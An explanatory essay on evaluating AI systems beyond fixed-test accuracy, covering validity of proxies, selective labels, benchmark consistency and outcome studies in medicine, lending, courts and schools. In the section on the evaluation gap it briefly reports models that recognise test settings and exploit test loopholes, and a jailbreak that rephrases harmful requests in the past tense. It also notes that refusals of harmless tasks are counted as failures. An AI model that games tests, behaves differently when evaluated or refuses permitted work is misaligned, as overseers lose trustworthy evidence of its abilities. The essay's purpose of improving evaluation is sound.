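# How to judge AI systems in use: criteria beyond accuracy on a fixed dataset

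## What accuracy on a fixed test set measures

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems read scans, grade essays and flag benefit claims. The usual way to judge such a system is to run it on a fixed set of examples with known answers and measure its accuracy, the share it gets right. Researchers have long compared models, the trained programs at the core of AI systems, in this way. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) points out that marketing, procurement guidelines and public policy now also use these scores as evidence of how a product will perform in daily use. But accuracy on a fixed test set measures only how well the system handles the examples in that set.

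### How a held-out test works

Developers start with past cases, such as scans with a later diagnosis, for which somebody has recorded the right answer (the label). They fit the model on most of the cases (the training set) and hold back the rest (the test set). Then they run the finished model on the test set and compare its outputs with the labels. They hold cases back because a model can memorise its training cases, so success on those shows little about how it will do on new ones.

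If the test cases are a random draw from the cases the model will meet later, and nobody has used them to build it, the score is a fair estimate of future accuracy. For accuracy p on n cases, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). A model that gets 79% of 894 cases right has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 76% to 82%.

A test score is less trustworthy if developers have already used the test cases to build or choose models. Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that a developer who tries many models on one test set and keeps the winner will report too high a score, because part of the winner's lead is luck. Whole research fields do this with benchmarks, which are shared test sets with fixed scoring rules. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the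 Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt observes that under statistical theory, test sets should be kept locked away, but researchers put them on the internet.

### The main measures on one table

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, try out 32 performance measures on a single example. ADNEX is a model that estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and surgeons can use the estimate to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Its developers built it on patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. The test cases were 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, which makes this a stricter test than a random split of one dataset. With an alarm that rings at an estimated probability of 10% or more, the counts were:

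| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm rings | 414 (true alarms) | 164 (false alarms) | 578 |
| Alarm stays silent | 20 (missed) | 296 (correct all-clears) | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

- **Accuracy** is the share of all cases the alarm gets right: (414 + 296) / 894, or 79%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of malignant tumours that set off the alarm: 414 / 434, or 95%.
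- **Specificity** is the share of benign tumours that leave it silent: 296 / 460, or 64%.

Two further measures need the estimated probabilities, which the table reduces to ring or no ring. One is the AUC (area under the curve), which measures discrimination, or how well the model ranks cases. Pairing every woman who has a malignant tumour with every woman who has a benign one gives 434 × 460 = 199,640 pairs. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the woman with the malignant tumour received the higher probability. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1; ADNEX scored 0.91.

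The other is calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among women with an estimated probability of 20%, about 20% should turn out to have a malignant tumour. ADNEX underestimated the risk overall. Its probabilities added up to about 353 malignant tumours, but there were 434, or 23% more.

A model can have a high AUC and still perform terribly at a decision threshold. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100, as Van Calster and colleagues suggest, leaves the AUC at 0.91 because the order of the women does not change. But no woman then reaches the 10% threshold, so the model flags none of the 434 malignant tumours.

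Accuracy can also fall when a model improves. Van Calster and colleagues corrected ADNEX's probabilities, which had been too low. At the 10% threshold, the corrected model missed fewer malignant tumours but flagged more benign ones, and its accuracy fell. The threshold is that low because a missed cancer does more harm than an unnecessary operation, but accuracy counts both errors equally.

Accuracy is most misleading when the condition is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people are ill. A program that never flags anyone is right about the 9,900 healthy people and wrong about the 100 ill ones, so it has 99% accuracy and zero sensitivity. A program that flags 90 of the ill people and 495 of the healthy ones has an accuracy of just under 95%, so anyone choosing by accuracy would pick the program that detects no illness. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians,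 warns of this problem in screening for rare conditions. Checking calibration alone would not reveal it either. A program that gives everyone a 1% risk is perfectly calibrated on average, but its AUC of 0.5 shows that it cannot distinguish ill people from healthy ones.

### What the score takes for granted

Anyone who treats a test score as a forecast of performance in use assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases, that the labels are right, that all errors are equally serious, and that using the system changes nothing.

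Researchers usually test models on data that resembles the training data. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 200 papers from leading conferences on language and image processing. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 used test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and only 53 used any other kind (some did both). Testing this way is sensible for comparing learning methods, but it is much less informative for a hospital whose patients differ from those in the dataset. Even quite small differences can change the accuracy score. According to the position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025), when researchers recreated the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections, the models kept their ranking but their accuracy scores changed.

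*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which covers exactly the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because the test contains only a sample of that population, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. Users may also ask questions unlike those in the test, and the mix of questions can change over the years (drift).

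Test labels can be unreliable. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from questions that people find easy, grouped into families of near-identical variants. They dropped families whose lead question too many human testers got wrong, which left 251. An audit then removed 115 of these, nearly half, for ambiguous wording or images, wrong reference answers, unfaithful variants or problems with automatic grading. Without the audit, those faults would have affected the scores. Even an accurate label can be a proxy for the quantity that matters, as when health spending is used to represent health need.

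Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, each as one error in 894 cases, though hardly any patient would consider them equally bad.

The last assumption, that predictions don't affect outcomes, is the easiest to overlook because it is true on a fixed test set, where the outcomes have already happened. In use, a prediction can change treatment and therefore the outcome. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will do badly even with a demanding therapy. Doctors withhold the therapy, the patients do badly, and the prediction appears correct. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) call such cases harmful self-fulfilling prophecies, and show that a model can keep good discrimination or calibration after deployment while patients end up worse off. Repeating the accuracy test on new data from the ward would therefore not necessarily reveal the harm.

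### From model to deployed system

A held-out test evaluates the model alone, by checking its outputs on a set of inputs. But people are affected by the whole deployed system, which also includes the staff, rules, software and resources that connect the model to real cases. Accuracy describes only the first step in that system, where the model makes a prediction. A person or a rule then turns the prediction into a decision, and the decision leads to an outcome.

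When a hospital model predicts that a patient is about to deteriorate, a nurse decides whether to call the doctor, and the patient may or may not recover. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a framework for clinicians, treats such a tool as unready for practice if nobody can say what should happen differently when the alert appears.

A school might use a model to predict which pupils will fail mathematics, and the head teacher might assign tutoring based on those predictions. If the school can pay for only ten places and forty pupils need one, a second tutor would help more than a more accurate model.

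Suppose a model in a benefits office flags two claims as probably containing a mistake, and is correct both times. One caseworker phones the claimant and corrects the form. Another suspends the payment, and the family misses its rent.

For this reason, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) argues for evaluating predictive models as parts of a policy intervention, and warns that institutions that only maximise accuracy may harm the people they mean to help. How predictions are used in decisions also varies between workplaces. Jabbour, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"*, note that a model's output may be one piece of evidence among many, or a draft decision that a person confirms or revises. A model with the same test score could have very different effects in those two roles.

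### Why fixed tests became standard

According to Hardt, fixed test sets appeared in the late 1950s, based on little more than common sense, and became popular in the late 1980s. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces how they went from a tool for funding decisions to the dominant way of evaluating models.

Fixed test sets were cheap to run. Weidinger and colleagues recall that anyone could download the older language tests to a laptop and run them within a few hours. That is changing. Running HELM, a broad suite of language tests, on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones. Fixed test sets were also repeatable, and they allowed fair comparisons between rival models, which Jabbour and colleagues give as a main reason for their dominance. A team that claimed a better method had to demonstrate it on examples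 that everyone else could also use.

Fixed test sets have worked, at least for ranking models. The strongest evidence in the Max Planck Institute essay is ImageNot, a dataset that researchers filled with noisy web data so that it would resemble ImageNet only in size. They retrained the important ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, and the models ranked in the same order. The accuracy figures do not carry over, even between similar datasets. A fixed test is therefore a decent way to choose between two models, but a poor basis for promising a clinic that a model will be 94% accurate in use.

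For today's language models, even the ranking is less reliable. They train on huge crawls of the web, so outsiders cannot tell how much test-like material a model has already seen, and a weaker model may score higher because it has seen more. When a ranking combines many tasks, adding weak models to the comparison can also change the order at the top.

### The gap between tests and use

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and calls this the "evaluation gap". More than 100 experts helped to produce the report, which covers general-purpose AI (models that handle many kinds of task) and research published before December 2025.

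Bengio and colleagues trace the gap to three limits of current testing. First, many benchmarks don't measure the ability they were designed to measure. On multiple-choice questions, for example, a model can often reach the right answer by a shortcut. Second, benchmark scores don't reliably predict how a model will behave with real users. Third, no set of tests can cover every way a model might fail, because users can type anything. Researchers have bypassed safety training, for example, just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

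The most informative study Bengio and colleagues cite examined language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. A second study, of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, found that models with strong benchmark results gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. Bengio and colleagues cite no rate for these answers, so the study is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

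They also report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real deployment and that some exploit loopholes in the tests, neither of which the ovarian tumour model could do. As a result, a dangerous ability could go undetected until after release.

More recent models still show this gap. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required success on all four variants of a question, four times each, the average fell to 85.8%. If errors occurred at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get sixteen straight successes only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The actual figure is much higher, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. A user whose work involves one of those questions will see the system fail repeatedly, at a rate well above the 3% average.

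The gap persists partly because few evaluators have looked at how AI systems are used. According to Weidinger and colleagues, fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and similar content) had considered how people and the system interact by December 2023.

A fixed test leaves these questions open:

- Does the metric stand for what people care about, or for something easier to record?
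- Do decisions and outcomes improve compared with what would have happened without the system?
- How many false alarms is one true alarm worth, and who bears the cost of each?
- Do the people who use the system follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong?
- How do patients, pupils and claimants change their behaviour once a system scores them?
- Will the metric mean the same thing in a few years?
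- Does an explanation of an output report what actually produced it, and does it help anyone catch a mistake?
- Who can get the information needed to check or contest a decision?
- How should an organisation go on testing a system after launch?

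## Whether the metric measures what matters

A hospital that wants to help its sickest patients has to judge sickness by something it already records, such as diagnoses or bills, because its database has no entry for sickness itself. Validity is how well the resulting number supports the claim people base on it. Reliability is how closely the results agree when someone repeats the measurement.

A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Two clerks who add up the same patient's bills will reach the same total, but the total may still be a poor guide to how ill the patient is. One way to see the difference is to split a measurement into parts:

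measured value = true value + systematic error + random error

Repeating a measurement exposes random error, which changes each time, but not systematic error, which stays the same. If the systematic error is equal for all patients, the metric at least ranks them in the right order. If it is larger for one group, the metric predictably ranks patients in that group too high or too low relative to the others.

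### From a concept to a number

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in a position paper that treats the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social science measurement, adapt a framework from political science with four levels. For health need, the levels might look like this:

1. The background concept is everything people mean by health need, including pain, the risk of dying, disability and care that a patient should have had but didn't get.
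2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, for example "the number of chronic conditions that will need treatment next year".
3. The measurement instrument is the procedure that produces the number, such as a program that counts certain diagnosis codes in a patient's record.
4. The measurement is the result for one patient, say, four conditions.

Mistakes can be made both in defining a metric and in writing the program that computes it. A definition that leaves out pain is a conceptual mistake, which better software will not fix. Operational mistakes, such as a program skipping one of the diagnosis codes, can occur even when the definition is fine.

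Wallach and colleagues want evaluators to separate errors in a concept's definition from errors in the instrument that measures it, partly because different people can spot them. Many patients who couldn't check a scoring program could still object to a definition. When the team worked on measuring text that demeans social groups, for example, its list of harmful patterns had left out calling disabled people "inspirational". According to Wallach and colleagues, machine learning researchers often go from the background concept to the instrument without first settling on a definition, which leaves it unclear exactly what the instrument is supposed to measure.

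### An algorithm that predicted cost in place of need

US health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find candidates. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outsiders rarely see how such products work, but the researchers had the inputs, the scores, the prediction target and the patients' later health records.

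The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, but not their race, to predict their total medical costs in the next. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme. The hospital asked doctors to consider it for patients above the 55th.

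The algorithm predicted costs well, and its predictions were about equally well calibrated for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so an auditor who checked only costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

But when Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with health, they found a racial gap. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

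The reason was that Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Other research suggests several causes, including transport, work and childcare, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Cost therefore systematically understated Black patients' health needs relative to those of White patients, and a more accurate cost prediction would have reproduced this error more closely.

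To measure the error's effect, the researchers simulated a fair cut-off by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulated increase indicates the size of the gap, not the result of an actual replacement algorithm.

For a more realistic test, they trained three new models in the same way on the same data and changed only the target. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model rated highest, using patients held back from training:

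| Target of the model | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at identifying what it was trained to predict, but also had some success with the others. The models differed most in which people they would have selected.

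The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the company replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

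Doctors who reviewed the algorithm's output corrected very little of this disparity, so their review was no substitute for a better target. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

The number of chronic conditions is a proxy too. A condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it, so people who see doctors less often probably look healthier than they are. The sickest patients may not be the ones the programme helps most, and only a study of outcomes could show whether they are.

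As a measure of illness, health spending would have passed several of the validity checks that Wallach and colleagues describe. It looks reasonable (face validity), rises with other measures of illness (convergent validity), and helps predict later illness (predictive validity). It does worse on content validity, which is whether a measure covers the important parts of the concept, because spending omits care that people needed but never received. It also fails on discriminant validity because it partly tracks access to care rather than illness. The remaining checks are hypothesis validity, which is agreement with what researchers already know about the concept, and consequential validity, which covers the effects of using the measure. One effect of using spending was that sicker patients lost places to healthier ones.

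### Re-arrest as a proxy for re-offending

The hospital had a better measure of need in its own files, but courts have a harder problem. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges use risk assessment tools for decisions about release before trial. Judges want to know, among other things, whether a defendant will commit another crime. No database lists everyone who commits a crime, so developers often use arrests instead.

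Suppose 30% of released defendants commit a new offence in each of two towns. Police catch 60% of these offenders in the first town and 20% in the second, so the re-arrest rates are 18% and 6%. A model that predicts re-arrest perfectly would rate defendants in the first town as three times as risky on average, though the same share reoffend in both towns.

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021) found that the likelihood of arrest after a violent crime varied substantially with the type of offence and the place. It also varied with race, and for assault and robbery, arrests were generally more likely when the offender was White. One explanation the paper considers is that police put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes against Black victims. Critics of policing data usually worry about a different problem, that recorded crime reflects heavier scrutiny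 of some groups, as Obermeyer and colleagues mention.

The estimated link between race and arrest also changed depending on which crimes the researchers included, so developers cannot apply a single correction factor. The paper warns that tools trained on arrests can severely underestimate the risk of re-offending for some groups, such as sex offenders.

### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Even a perfect record of outcomes would leave out some people. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) writes it as

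Y = D × Y*

A bank that wants to predict which loan applicants would default can observe defaults only among those it approved. Its records show no default for a refused applicant, just as they do for a customer who repaid, so an analyst who overlooks this will count every refused applicant as safe. Leaving out the refused applicants avoids that mistake, but the accuracy score then covers only the people approved by earlier decisions.

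Take a bank that has approved 600 of 1,000 applicants and wants to test a new model that flags likely defaulters. The second column below is information that the bank does not have:

| | Approved | Refused | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 60 | 160 | 220 |
| Flagged by the model | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Flagged and would default | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Model is right | 540 | 240 | 780 |
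| Accuracy | 90% | 60% | 78% |

The bank would report 90%, but the true figure is 78%. In this example the model does worse on the refused applicants because the loan officers knew things that were not on the form. An applicant might have been evasive in the interview but look on paper just like a customer who repaid. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation*, such private information is likely to affect judges' release decisions too. The 90% would instead be too low if the officers had refused only hopeless cases, which any model would recognise.

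In bail cases, evaluators lack the outcomes they need for the decisions an algorithm would change. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) points out that the relevant outcome is missing when the algorithm would release someone the judge detained, or detain someone the judge released. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) still treats the problem as unavoidable, because only one of each defendant's possible outcomes can be observed.

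A common correction is to give extra weight to approved people who resemble the refused ones. This works only if every kind of person had some chance of approval. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is often untrue, because some defendants are ineligible for bail and there are no released defendants like them to reweight. The paper proposes filling part of the gap by treating experts' consistent decisions about a type of case as some evidence of the missing outcome. But this relies on the experts being right when they agree, and a court may have bought the model because it doubted that they were.

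### Do language-model benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

The loan model has a clear target, since a customer either defaults or doesn't. Developers of language models want to measure "reasoning" or "harmlessness", but people disagree about what those words mean. Wallach and colleagues note that one mathematics benchmark starts from problem-solving ability and another from AI's potential contribution to mathematical research. On some mathematics benchmarks, scores also correlate with how often particular numbers occur in a model's training data, which should be irrelevant to reasoning.

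The largest review of this question is *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). It started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences. Keyword searches and screening narrowed these to 445 papers that introduced a language-model benchmark, which 29 experts then read.

About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. While 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, only 16.0% reported uncertainty or used statistical tests when comparing models. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences, so it may not describe the tests in today's product announcements.

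The experts' reading was itself a measurement, and Bean and colleagues checked its reliability by having 46 papers reviewed twice. Their statistic, the Brennan–Prediger kappa, corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p − 1/q) / (1 − 1/q)

Here p is the share of answers on which two reviewers agree and q is the number of possible answers. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 at perfect agreement. The average was 0.524, which corresponds to agreeing 76% of the time on a yes-or-no question. This agreement is moderate, so differences of a few percentage points in the review's results should not carry much weight.

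Bean and colleagues also assess GSM8K, a popular set of school math word problems, and judge it generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics. It is less convincing as a test of "logical reasoning", because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a wrong answer doesn't show which skill failed. Models have also scored significantly lower on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions were in their training data.

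*More than Marketing* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in research, product development or policy, or had decided against using them. A low score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high score did not guarantee deployment. Product and policy staff often found benchmarks inadequate for real decisions, and some built their own tests.

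### When being right once is not enough

Single-try accuracy is often a poor measure of whether a system is dependable, so *Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark of easy questions, also scores consistency. Kelly and colleagues use "reliability" to mean how consistently a model answers correctly, which is different from the reliability of a measurement.

They put each question to a model six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the ordinary accuracy is c/6. The probability that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

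C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. With five correct answers out of six, accuracy is 83%, but the probability of four correct answers is only 5/15, or 33%. The score for a family of four variants is the product of their four probabilities. A model that makes one mistake in the 24 answers for a family therefore has an accuracy of 96% on it and a consistency score of 33%.

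The five best models averaged only 86% on consistency, which also separates models that look similar on accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 6.6 percentage points on a single try (91.2% against 97.8%) but by 29.4 points on consistency (63.0% against 92.4%).

The top five models solved at least one question in every family, so the models mostly had the necessary ability. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Failing one question only weakly predicted failure on its variants. So a clerk who sees a system handle one form correctly learns less than one would think about whether it will handle a nearly identical form correctly.

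A model's score also depends on what counts as a failure. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures, arguing that a model should not refuse harmless, basic tasks. Counting refusals and technical failures as correct is also defensible, and would raise Claude Opus 5.5's consistency score from 63.0% to 67.4%, but it would change what the score measures.

The benchmark does not measure how often models fail in daily use. It includes only questions that at least one model got wrong during development, so it concentrates on weak spots. Of the 18 models tested, 16 came out after the questions were finished, so most were not used to pick the questions. The benchmark also lacks a fair human comparison for consistency, because people answered only the lead question of each family, once each. They got 90.8% right on the questions that remained in the benchmark.

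### If every metric is a proxy

A sceptic might object that no evaluator can ever meet a demand for valid metrics, because nobody can observe health, reasoning or safety directly, so every metric is a proxy.

The premise is largely true. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that there is no single precise way to measure health, and Wallach and colleagues admit that "sufficiently valid" has no definitive standard, though they ask for stronger evidence when the stakes are higher. But validity is a matter of degree, and the same number can be good evidence for one claim and useless for another.

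*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the reports that US regulators collect on self-driving cars' crashes and on "disengagements" during test drives. These reports are useful for spotting failures, but they can't show which company has the safest cars. A company that drives more miles will have more crashes, and one that tests on difficult streets will have more disengagements. A study of 7.14 million driverless miles by Waymo took distance into account and compared the crashes with a benchmark for human drivers. Lin and colleagues consider that stronger evidence for a comparison, but only for similar roads and conditions.

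Evaluators can also try several proxies to find out how much the choice matters. In the care-management study, the three prediction targets were highly correlated, and a developer could have defended any of them, but the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with one target as with another. This method is weaker when the proxies share a flaw, as spending and diagnoses do, since both depend on a patient getting to a doctor.

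Another method is sensitivity analysis, changing an uncertain assumption to see how far the result moves. The bank in the example knows that its model is right about 540 approved applicants. The model's accuracy would be 54% if it were wrong about all 400 refused applicants, and 94% if it were right about all of them. That range is too wide to be much use. But if the bank assumes that the model is right about at least half of the refused applicants, and does no better on them than on the approved ones, the range narrows to between 74% and 90%. Anyone who finds this assumption too generous can replace it and recalculate the range.

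The most convincing method is to measure the missing quantity directly on a sample. The bank could lend to 50 refused applicants chosen at random. If the model was right about 30 of them, the bank would estimate the model's overall accuracy at 78%, with a 95% interval of roughly 73% to 83%. In the example, about 20 of those loans would go bad, and the bank would have to accept those losses to get the information. A hospital could likewise fully examine a random sample of patients and compare the results with their scores. These checks need repeating, because a proxy can stop working once people start to aim at it.

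Courts have fewer options, because they can hardly release dangerous defendants at random, and no examination reveals whether someone has committed a crime that the police never solved. A tool trained on arrests may still predict re-arrest quite well, and its developers can claim only that, not that it predicts crime.

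## Whether decisions and outcomes improve

An outcome evaluation compares how people fare when an organisation uses a system with how they would have fared without it. If Y(1) is a person's outcome with the system and Y(0) the same person's outcome without it, the effect is

Y(1) − Y(0)

Nobody can observe the same person's outcome both with and without an AI system's intervention. A student who graduated after receiving a warning label might have graduated without it. Evaluators have to estimate the missing outcome from other people, and most of the difficulty is in finding people who are similar enough.

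### Why an accurate prediction can change nothing

Suppose a model correctly flags 1,000 students who are at risk of dropping out. Counsellors look up 600 of them and already knew that 420 were struggling, so 180 students get help they would otherwise have missed. If that help raises a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, the model leads to nine extra graduates. A more accurate model would hardly change that number, because it is limited by what happens after the prediction.

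Staff may ignore a system's output. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers got a tool that suggested the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely disregarded its suggestions. Ignoring a tool is sometimes reasonable. In an outside test, the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning tool widely used in US hospitals, missed 67% of patients with sepsis yet raised alerts for 18% of all inpatients.

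In other cases staff believe the prediction but have no way to act on it. In breast screening, they can act by offering an MRI scan. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports on women whose mammograms looked clear but whom an AI model rated as high-risk. Those who then had an MRI scan had a rate of "early detection failure" more than five times lower. This benefit depended on the scans, which found the cancers, so a clinic that bought the model but had no free scanner would get the same risk scores without the benefit.

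A prediction can also be redundant. Without a model, an organisation would probably use a manual rule, such as priority categories for housing, rather than choose people at random. The model has to do better than that rule. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* uses the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for this alternative.

### Four ways to estimate the effect

**Randomised trials** assign the system to people by lottery. Apart from the system, the two groups differ only by chance, so the difference between their average outcomes estimates its effect. This assumes that one group's treatment does not affect the other group. A doctor who sees alerts for half her patients may become more watchful with the rest, which would make the system look less useful than it is. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem with a cluster-randomised trial, which randomises whole wards or schools.

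NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial in which some of 74 hospital units got a warning algorithm that analyses nurses' notes and the rest did not. Among about 60,000 admissions, 0.55% of patients died in units with the algorithm and 0.95% in units without it, a difference of one death per 250 admissions.

Trials of rare outcomes have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

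n = 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

people, where p is the average rate of the outcome and d is the difference between the groups. A fall in deaths from 0.95% to 0.55% requires about 7,400 patients per group. A trial that randomises wards needs more, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes.

**Staggered rollouts** give every site the system at different times, ideally in random order. Sites still waiting serve as the comparison. Suppose deaths per 1,000 patients fall from 50 to 40 in a hospital that has just launched the system, and from 48 to 43 in one that has not. The estimated effect is the difference between the two falls, or 5 fewer deaths per 1,000. This assumes that both hospitals would otherwise have followed the same trend. The estimate is unreliable if the keenest hospitals launch first and were already improving, or if the launches are so close together that there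 is little time to compare sites with and without the system.

**Regression discontinuity** is useful when a cut-off on a score decides who gets help. People just above and just below the cut-off are nearly alike, so a jump in outcomes at that point is probably due to the help. Evaluators have to assume that nothing else changes at the same score and that nobody can manipulate scores to move people across the cut-off. The estimate applies only to people near the cut-off, who may be a small and unusual group among those the system scores.

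**Before-and-after comparisons** are the easiest design to carry out and the weakest, because they isolate a system's effect only if nothing else important changed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* reports that pretrial detention in New Jersey has fallen by 67% since the state introduced algorithmic risk assessment for defendants in 2017. But such tools are often introduced alongside wider reforms of bail and prosecution, and comparing detention before and after cannot separate the algorithm's effect from theirs. Similarly, a hospital that buys a warning system after an unusually bad year will probably have a better year next, even if the system has no effect.

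### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012 Wisconsin launched the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS). Each year it used more than 40 pieces of information to estimate how likely each student in grades 5 to 8 was to finish high school on time, and labelled the student low, moderate or high risk. School counsellors used the labels mainly to sort new ninth-graders. The state recommended that they start with the high-risk group, about 11% of students, but schools decided what kind of help to give.

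Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, followed about 215,000 students from eighth grade to the end of high school. The students' risk labels predicted on-time graduation well. Nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and just under 70% of those labeled high-risk. The AUC was 0.80.

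We cannot tell from these figures whether DEWS helped anyone. If schools had helped every student labeled high-risk to graduate, the label would have looked worthless as a prediction. Students did graduate more often than their scores implied, but either the help worked or the scores may simply have underestimated their chances.

The scores were also more pessimistic for some groups than for others. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White students scored around 35 out of 100 and non-White students around 60. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would therefore reach White students before non-White students at equal risk.

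To estimate the effect of the label, Perdomo and colleagues used regression discontinuity. The state called a student high-risk if the score plus a margin of error, about 3 points for nearly everyone, was below 78.5. A student with a score of 75.4 was therefore high-risk, and one with 75.6 was moderate-risk. The researchers took students within one point of the cut-off and fitted the equation

Y = α + τH + β(u − t) + γ(u − t)H

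Y is 1 if the student graduated on time and 0 otherwise, H is 1 for a high-risk label, u is the score plus its margin, and t is the cut-off. The terms with β and γ let the chance of graduating on time rise or fall smoothly with the score on either side of the cut-off, and τ is the remaining jump at the cut-off.

They estimated that the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 11.6. Changing the label from low to moderate risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). An effect of 5 points would be impressive, since it is about the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. But the data are also consistent with no effect. Of the 215,000 students, only 1,888 were close enough to the cut-off to be included in the main estimate.

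The estimate may also understate what help can do. Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the education department's guide to the scores, allows schools to choose their own threshold. In a school that did so, crossing the official line may have changed very little. The study compares students with different labels near that line, so it does not test having DEWS against not having it.

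The help itself seems to have been limited. About two thirds of districts logged in at least once a year. García Mathewson reports in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that journalists found the state had not properly trained educators to understand the labels and act on them, and some students found the labels stigmatising. Earlier trials of similar systems were not encouraging either. Perdomo and colleagues note that in one trial, with 73 schools and roughly 38,000 students, the system slightly reduced chronic absence after a year but had no effect on suspensions or low grades.

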